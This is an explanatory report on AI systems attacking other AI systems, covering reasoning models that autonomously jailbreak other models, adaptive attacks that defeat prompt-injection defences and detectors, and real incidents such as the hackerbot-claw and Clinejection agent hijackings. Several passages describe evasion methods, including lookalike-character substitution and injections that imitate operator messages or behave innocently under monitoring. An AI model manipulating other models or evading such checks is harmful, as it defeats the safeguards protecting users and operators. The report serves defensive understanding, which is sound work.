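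These results don't measure how often filters fail. Antivirus software faces the same undecidable problem, and companies still run it because it stops a lot of malware. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that refuses everything it can't verify. At the extreme, such a filter allows only messages on an approved list, which is safe but makes the model far less useful. Glukhov and colleagues don't analyse defences that read a model's internal activations, although they doubt anyone could guarantee that those would work.

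They recommend treating this as a computer security problem and limiting what untrusted text can reach. Hyland-Wood and colleagues draw the boundary more precisely, between meaning that a rule can always decide and meaning that it can't. A rule can decide which tool an agent called, on whose behalf and how many times before, but not whether a message to another agent is misleading.

### Models without the restriction

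An attacker with an unrestricted model needs none of these tricks. The easiest source is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that once a developer releases such a model, it can't monitor use, run classifiers on private copies, close a user's account or withdraw the model.

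A downloaded model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but its new owner can train that away. Murphy and colleagues gave four models further training on harmful questions and answers. On a standard test, the models' harmfulness scores rose from at most 6% to above 80%, and they went from refusing almost everything to rarely refusing. The researchers retrained three of them, closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through the companies' own customisation services. They thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attack on the closed models. A company can add that filter to its own service but can't impose it on a downloaded copy.

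Attackers often don't even need to retrain the model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, and got past this by asking again a few times. A model that refuses four times out of five will still comply at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time, if the tries are independent. A hosted service could notice the repeated attempts, but nobody is monitoring them when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes met no resistance when they asked Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to help with offensive hacking.

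An attacker who buys resold access still uses the provider's model and is normally still subject to its classifiers, but the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the attacker's. Vetting and bans therefore apply to the reseller. If the account has vetted access, the attacker would also get its looser restrictions. A reseller with many accounts could also supply the separate identities that a split attack needs.

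Attackers already use both routes. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by agents running on hacking software originally meant for authorised security tests. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one such package, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

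Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference that older open models work well enough for many of the groups his company tracks. He said the models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker who is refused can start a new session. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an agent the target's name, asked for a way in and offered almost no further guidance. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The NCSC's statement and Loui's example concern attacks on organisations in general, but the same models could just as easily write misleading notes for another company's agent.

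### What restrictions still achieve

Restricting the best closed models may seem pointless if free, open-weight ones are good enough for attackers. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, open-weight models have become extremely useful for various offensive hacking tasks. They can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

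Attackers who switch to open-weight models lose some hacking ability. In July, AISI judged that the best open-weight models it had tested were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

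The most capable models can improve a lot in a few months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models' safeguards therefore withhold a hacking ability that attackers probably can't yet get from a model they can download.

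They will probably be able to before long, so the restriction mainly delays attackers. AISI argues that defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use the delay to find and repair weaknesses. Many organisations evidently don't use it, and an attacker doesn't need the best model to get in through an old, unrepaired flaw. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

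Restrictions on hosted models also create chances to catch attackers. Splitting a task takes planning and extra accounts, and each extra request may leave a trace. Because the espionage group used a hosted model, Anthropic could close the group's accounts and warn its victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have been watching, and the victims would have had to notice the attack themselves.

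The NCSC says that the new hacking agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now, though it warns that future versions may be stealthier. The noise comes from agents probing every system an organisation exposes to the internet. A false note to Ana's reviewing agent creates no such noise, because it is a single message among many honest ones.

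## AI models that talk other models out of their safeguards

To jailbreak a model, a person has to invent a false purpose or a disguise, read the refusal and try again. Another AI model can do this too. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested how well four reasoning models do it without human help after the first instruction. Reasoning models work through a problem in private text before they answer, so an attacking model can plan its next message without the target seeing the plan.

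### Four attackers and nine targets

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker tried 70 harmful requests on each of nine target models, with a separate conversation for each request, for a total of 2,520 conversations. The requests fell into seven domains: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poison and weapons. The attacker's instructions contained the request, advice on handling refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. Each conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns. The target saw the whole conversation but not the attacker's instructions.

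When the researchers left out that advice and gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker didn't appear able to succeed. The attackers ran the conversations on their own, but they mostly used the strategies the researchers had suggested.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 judged each of the target's replies, scoring its harm from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so each scored its own replies too. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages agreed closely with the judges' averages. The judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, which matters because only a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak. The researchers also couldn't check whether most of the harmful instructions would work.

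In one control experiment, the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly. The average score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3, which did worst, gave a top-scoring answer to only three of them. The bare requests rarely worked, but the comparison with the conversations is uneven because each target had only one chance to give a harmful answer to a direct request, compared with 40 across four ten-turn conversations.

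The other control used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on ten of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning is essential. But reasoning is not sufficient, because Qwen3 235B also reasons and its targets' average harm score was 0.55, even lower than the 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3's targets. Qwen3 often told the target its tactics, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

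### What the 97% figure counts

The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as a success if at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced a top-scoring reply. This rate can be very high even when most conversations fail. For example, if each pairing had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 98% of requests (1 − 0.9³⁶).

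The rates for individual models are also shares of requests. An attacker's rate is the share for which it succeeded against at least one target, and a target's rate is the share for which at least one attacker succeeded against it.

| Model | Role | Requests broken, of 70 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71% |
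| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 3% |

The other two targets, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, fell between the extremes.

At least 10% of the 2,520 conversations succeeded, because the target rows add up to 255 broken requests and each required at least one successful conversation. At most 23% of the conversations about drugs succeeded, because a successful conversation needs at least one top-scoring reply out of ten, and 2.31% of replies to requests about drugs reached the top score. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 79% for cybercrime, the domain with the most top-scoring replies.

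The same attackers with the same instructions overcame DeepSeek-V3's safeguards on 63 requests and Claude 4 Sonnet's on two. Claude refused in about half of its replies, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-V3. Developers can evidently do a lot to make a model resist persuasion, but the experiment didn't test how often each model also refuses honest users.

### Why a conversation can get past a refusal

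A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so an attacker can build up gradually to a harmful request that would be easy to recognise on its own. Earlier turns can establish an innocent purpose, and each new question can ask for only slightly more than the target has already given. If the target compares each request only with the previous one, it may never refuse. Hagendorff and colleagues found flattery or other attempts to build rapport in 85% of the attackers' messages, and a claimed educational or research purpose in 69%.

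Training may also leave models less prepared for long conversations. According to a 2026 survey of jailbreaks, also titled *SoK*, most safety training data consists of short exchanges with a single request. In tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), prompts that looked harmless on their own became effective jailbreaks as part of a conversation, and attacks with more turns succeeded more often.

But more turns also mean more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues gave several methods the same number of queries. A method that escalates over a conversation did worse overall than two methods that repeatedly rewrite a single request based on the target's answers, though it did better on the more resistant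 targets.

The attacker trained for *PsychJail* (2026) usually succeeded with its first message, so a well-chosen approach can make it unnecessary to wear the target down over several turns. This doesn't show that later turns are useless, because the attacker's training rewarded early success.

The ability to learn from a refusal probably matters as much as the gradual build-up. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared an attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that could learn succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Both attackers were trying to make a model break its operator's instructions, but the same advantage should apply to harmful requests.

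Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simple defence against escalation. They added a fixed note to every incoming message telling the target to refuse if any earlier message had asked for or worked towards something harmful. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten requests, only 5 of 900 messages produced a top-scoring reply. They didn't adapt the attack to the note, and they left open how much the note would make the target less helpful to honest users.

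### Alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues warn that more capable models could make AI less safe overall, because their reasoning helps them defeat the safeguards of earlier, less capable models. The researchers call this "alignment regression".

Four attackers are too few to establish such a trend. They also come from four companies and differ in size, training and how readily they attack, so their results can't isolate the effect of capability. The least successful attacker failed partly because it strayed from its task. The experiment does show that some reasoning models available in 2025 could jailbreak other models of about the same age.

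Panfilov and colleagues tested the relation between capability and jailbreaking on a much larger scale. They removed the safety training from 22 models and ran more than 600 pairings of attackers and targets. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, but targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak.

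They found that success depends mainly on the gap between the two models. If a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and target as fractions, their median curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The success rate is the share of requests that the attacker breaks within a limited number of attempts. When both models score 62%, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If the target scores 85% instead, the rate falls to 5%. If the attacker scores 85% and the target 62%, it rises to 80%.

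This supports part of the claim about alignment regression. When a stronger model comes out, older models that companies still use become easier to attack. But if attackers and targets improve together, the gap between them stays the same and so does the success rate. Safeguards would get worse overall only if the ability to attack grew faster than the ability to resist.

Exam scores also miss the effect of specialised training, whether of the attacker or the target. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this was due to the models' safety training, which also led Llama 2 models to refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, and the resulting model, GPT-Red, found more working attacks than the original GPT-5.5 did with the same tools. A developer can therefore produce a much better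 attacker without making the model much more capable in general.

### Newer attackers and targets

All the models in the Hagendorff study have since been replaced by stronger ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used small open-weight models without safeguards to attack three newer Claude models, with 7,826 harmful requests and two attack methods. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1.

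Fable 5.1, the newest target, was the weakest, but Franco had also switched to a newer attacker for it, which may explain some of the difference. Fable 5 was the most resistant partly because it replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, a method that searches through many rewordings succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. But rewording the request persuasively just once worked in 0.7% of answered attempts on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1, so a model's resistance to persuasion can apparently get worse from one version to the next.

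A stronger attacker succeeded far more often. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a library of attack programs to a coding agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K3, and allowed it up to ten queries for each of 50 harmful requests. It got past the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 on 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 80%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Franco's, because an attack counted as successful if any of the ten queries worked, and a single model judged the answers. Earlier practice on a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, may also have raised the rate for Sol.

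Much of the attacker's success came from the library. On 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Kimi agent succeeded on 25% without the library and 75% with it. Ma and colleagues started with 47 published jailbreak methods, which an AI agent then revised and combined. The methods' average success rate rose from 18.8% before revision to 47.3% afterwards. An old attack that developers have learned to block can therefore still be useful to an AI system that can rework it.

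A developer's own safety scores are hard to interpret because they depend on which attacks it tests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks under identical conditions, and their success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. A company that tested only the least successful attacks would think the model secure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, warns that its safety scores are probably optimistic because the tests used a fixed set of prompts and no attacker adapted to the models' answers.

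Training a model against an AI attacker can help it resist at least the kinds of attack the attacker was trained to make. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the model in a prompt injection exercise. Ma and colleagues still jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request. GPT-Red had less training in jailbreaks and long conversations, so the resistance GPT-5.6 gained from its attacks may not extend to them.

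GPT-Red has also attacked a deployed agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office and talked to customers over chat. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by faking details that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

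### Training models to refuse to attack other models

The attackers in the Hagendorff study were ordinary models with their safety training in place, and they complied when told to jailbreak other models. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue on ethical grounds, but only after it recognised that the jailbreak had worked.

Other models have refused from the start. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, found that the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 strongly resisted jailbreaking other models, while the October version was willing. Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' safety training because models with that training usually refuse to jailbreak others. So some models already have this guardrail, but users can't rely on the next version to keep it.

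Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to jailbreak other models, as well as to resist being jailbroken. Developers could include requests to attack other models among the harmful requests they already use in refusal training. A casual attacker would then have to find another model or a way past the refusal.

A determined attacker could still do either. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who first jailbreaks a model can use it to attack others, including a copy of itself. The jailbroken model may still be a capable attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but the stronger Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. Because Ma and colleagues' best attacker ran on an open-weight model,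 refusals in closed models would not have stopped it.

The main objection to the proposal is that safety testing needs models that attack. Wallace and colleagues found that training against an attacker that keeps improving made targets more robust than training against a fixed one. Human testers may be a poor substitute in the long run, since Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will succeed less often as models become more capable than them.

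A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping an attacking model for its own use, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, or by offering one to vetted testers. Independent researchers without access to such a model would have to use open-weight models. If those were weaker than the best closed models, the researchers' tests would underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

Developers could avoid most of this drawback by distinguishing attacks that a user requests from those an agent starts on its own. Nobody had asked the AISI agent to plant instructions for other AI assistants. Testers ask for attacks explicitly, so a model that never tried to manipulate another AI system unprompted would be just as useful to them.

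## Filters on what the target AI reads

Even if every major developer trained its models not to attack other AI systems, Ben could find a model that doesn't refuse. Ana can't control which model he uses, but she can control what happens to his text before her reviewing agent acts on it. The text may be a proposed code change, a web page or a message from another agent, and up to five defences may apply to it. Software can mark it as untrusted, a detector can scan it for signs of known attacks, and a guard model can judge it in context. If the text gets through, the agent's own model should have been trained not to follow instructions in it. Finally, a reviewer, usually another model, can check the action that the agent proposes.

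*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks, against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. In most of these attacks, a program proposed a text, scored the target's response, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported that almost no attacks worked. The adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 on more than 90% of test items.

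| Defence | How it works | Items on which the adaptive attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
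| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks in the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks in the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | 100% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The rates don't rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept the test that each defence's own developers had used.

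### Marking untrusted text

Marking leaves the outside text in place and adds signals around it. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the text the model should trust from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. Both take little extra compute, and neither blocks any text, so honest contributions still reach the model.

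But the model can ignore the markers, and in the role confusion experiments the style of a passage mattered more than its label. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% against these two defences when they used the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. Their adaptive search then raised the rate above 95% for both. A common trick was to present the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do the user's. Reminding the agent of the user's request doesn't help then, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

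### Detectors trained on known attacks

Most detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary text and known attacks. They score each incoming text and are fast enough to run on everything an agent reads, but they can miss attacks that differ from their training examples.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, showed that small changes to the text can get an attack past a filter. They tested six guardrail systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. One set of attacks altered the characters, for example by adding invisible ones or swapping letters for lookalikes. The other replaced or misspelled the words that most influenced the detector. A large model can often still read the altered text.

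| Detector | Injections missed after character changes | Injections missed after word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Vijil | 88% | 15% |

The sixth system, from Nvidia, detects only jailbreaks, and it missed 73% of those altered by character changes. All these rates are averages over several techniques, and they include every text the detector classified as harmless, even if an agent would not have obeyed it.

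Meta's detector resisted word changes well and character changes badly, while the newer Protect AI detector did the reverse. A defender can fix much of the character problem by removing invisible characters and replacing lookalikes with standard characters before the scan. Word changes are harder to undo because the result can read as ordinary writing. An attacker can also use one detector to prepare an attack on another. Azure's system doesn't reveal its scores, so Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's downloadable detector to work out which words mattered. This raised one method's success rate against Azure from 63% to 72%.

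An injection can also get past a detector without any disguise. Many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues read like routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate text.

### Guard models that read the context

A guard model can read the suspicious text along with context such as the user's request, the conversation so far and the agent's next step. It usually writes a short analysis and then a verdict. With this context, it could flag that Ana's agent has no record of the security check mentioned in Ben's note, which a detector that reads only the note can't do.

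The guard model is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. Data Sentinel tries to use this weakness to detect attacks. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. Nasr and colleagues beat it with texts that redefined the real task but still let the model repeat the key. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that hostile text can also overload a guard model. An attacker can use this to bypass the guard if the system fails open, meaning that it lets an action through when the check on it breaks or times out.

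Large models also raise many false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections were ones a working browser agent had met on real websites. The researchers asked large models to pick out the attacks, and compared them with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on similar pairs. The table shows results for HTML pages, with the middle column calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates.

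| Model | Injected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 declined to answer for at least a quarter of the pages, much as commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face's defenders.

The small detector also cost much less to run, about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. But it had an advantage in the test because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. That collection started with pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, so the test leaves out injections that both missed. If one page in 1,000 carries an injection, the detector's false alarm rate of 1.4% means it will wrongly flag about 14 clean pages for each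 attack it catches.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the format of the page. When Chen and colleagues converted the same pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarm rate rose to 7.4%. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, caught 74% of attacks in its best format, and 88% when a flag in any of three text formats counted as a detection. An operator therefore needs to test a detector on the format its agent reads.

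A separate guard can help even if it runs on the same model as the agent, because a model working on a task can follow an instruction that it would identify as an attack if asked. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the injected pages, and separately asked them whether the pages contained attacks. When a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the page in the separate test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

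### Training the target to rank its sources

Developers also train the agent's model to give the operator's instructions more weight than the user's, and to treat web pages and tool results only as information. They show it examples with planted instructions and reward it for continuing the original task. The model doesn't produce a separate verdict on what it reads, so a reviewer can only check whether it followed the planted instruction.

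Early versions of this ranking were weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites tests on GPT-4o-mini, an old model trained in this way, in which existing, unadapted attacks reached success scores of 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks. MetaSecAlign did much better against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96% with their search. Their attacks on the trained defences often worked by imitating a message from the operator, which the model had learned to obey.

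Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the model's current weaknesses, worked better. OpenAI followed the same principle when it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

Newer models do resist prompt injection better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fewer than 1% of the injections carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the problem was solved, they built 100 new scenarios in which an attacker tried to make an agent take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Harmless goals test only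 whether a model can distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's, whereas a model might refuse a harmful goal because it detects the harm, even if it can't tell who gave the instruction.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents running on Gemini 4 Argon that shared notes and looked at one another's best attempts. It had up to 320 tries per scenario. The swarm succeeded in 34% of scenarios against another copy of Argon, 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 99% against each of three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

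With 150 tries per scenario, swarms running on three earlier Gemini models never succeeded against Argon, while the Argon swarm succeeded in 13% of scenarios. Tests using only the earlier models would have missed this weakness. A model that passes its tests at release may therefore become vulnerable when a better attacker appears, even if the model itself is unchanged.

These experiments tested the Gemini models without the external filters that Google normally adds. In a smaller test with the filters on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The filters and the more harmful goals may both have made this test harder for the attacker, which also had far fewer tries.

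### Reviewing an action before it runs

The last check reviews the action an agent proposes, usually alongside the user's request, and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. It can stop an attack that every earlier defence missed, as long as the resulting action looks wrong. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, one layer scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. A second layer of classifiers performs this last check, reviewing actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. The second layer is also meant to catch an overeager agent that exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved.

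*Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a post on finisky's personal blog, reports that the reviewer fails closed. If it crashes, times out or gives an unreadable answer, the system blocks the action and asks the user. This is safer than letting the action through, but an attacker who can trigger the failure can hold up the agent's work, and a user who sees many such requests may stop reading them.

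MELON reviews actions by running the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material probably prompted it. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. Given MELON's design, the search produced injections that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

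A reviewer also has trouble with actions that are part of the agent's job. Ana's agent is supposed to merge code, so a merge looks suspicious only to a reviewer that can tell the code is bad. And if the attack changes only the agent's advice to Ana, there may be no action to review. Adaptive attacks by Chen and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted a particular answer, but in only 8% of tasks where the attacker wanted files or settings changed.

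### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on some earlier system. Developers can study it, and many train their defences on similar examples. A low attack success rate on the set shows that a defence stops those attacks, but an attacker who is blocked will try something else. Nasr and colleagues observe that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

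The effect is just as large with injections from real websites. Chen and colleagues replayed such injections unchanged against seven agents, and the injections worked on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. They then had AI models revise each failed injection, using a report on why the last attempt had failed, for up to 64 attempts in all. Success rose to 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five agents.

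Automated attacks can also make a defence look safer than it is. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. AI attackers have improved since then, but a person may still find an attack that an automated attacker misses.

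The results from adaptive attacks don't predict how often a defence will fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let those attacking detectors see the detector's score. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but didn't measure how much effort that takes. Many real attackers will copy an old injection and move on if it fails, so a detector that stops them is worth having.

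### How retries add up

Even a low success rate per attempt can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
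| 2% | 18% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |

A defence that cuts the success rate per attempt from 2% to 0.1% helps a lot against 200 attempts, but much less against several thousand. In the human competition, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions beat MELON, depending on the model behind it, yet the competitors eventually beat every challenge. The rate for one of those models was 0.3%, which gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 230 independent attempts.

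Real attempts are rarely independent. A 2% average could mean that the attack always works on 2% of targets and never on the rest, in which case 200 attempts on one target would still succeed only 2% of the time. Repeating the same text may also get the same response. But an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. The Argon swarm beat Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If every try had the same independent chance, the second figure would have been 26%, and if some scenarios were harder than others, it would have been lower. With only 100 scenarios, luck may explain part of the difference, but the difference is consistent with agents sharing what they learn.

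A rate limit reduces n in a given period. If Ben can submit only five changes a day and each has a 2% chance of success, he has about a 10% chance of succeeding on the first day, but he can still make all 200 attempts in 40 days. The limit gives Ana more time to notice him, but this helps only if she is looking for attacks.

Blocking can do more. Suppose each failed attempt gets Ben's account blocked with probability d. His chance of succeeding before that happens is

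p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 2% and Ana's system catches half of the failures, he has about a 4% chance of succeeding per account, no matter how many attempts he planned. With 50 accounts, his chance rises to 87%. As with split tasks, the protection depends on how hard it is to get another identity.

None of this helps if Ben practises on his own copy of Ana's agent. If he knows which model and instructions it uses, he can set up a copy and try injections until one works. Ana would see only the last attempt. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often publish their agents' configuration.

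### Two attacks on Claude-based agents

In February 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw searched the code-hosting site GitHub for badly configured projects. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes its attacks on at least seven of them. Most of the attacks exploited ordinary software flaws, but one targeted ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a change that replaced the project's file of instructions for Claude with instructions to alter the project's documentation and post a false approval. When that failed, the attacker tried again with instructions that resembled normal project policy. Claude recognised both attempts, refused, and warned the maintainers not to merge the changes.

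The project's configuration made the attack possible. Any GitHub user could start the reviewer, and the process it ran in had permission to change the code. But the project had limited the reviewer's tools to viewing changes, viewing issues, and posting comments. If the injection had worked, the reviewer could have posted the false approval but couldn't have changed any files.

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, had no such limit. In December 2025, it set up an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the agent had little access to the project's code but shared a store of temporary files with the process that published new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files and steal the publishing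 tokens.

In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan (2026), who discovered the flaw, found that instructions in a bug report's title were enough to take over the agent. They worked in every test he ran on his own copy of the project. He reported the flaw on January 1 and got no answer until he published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong token when it replaced its credentials. On February 17, someone used the token it should have deleted to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

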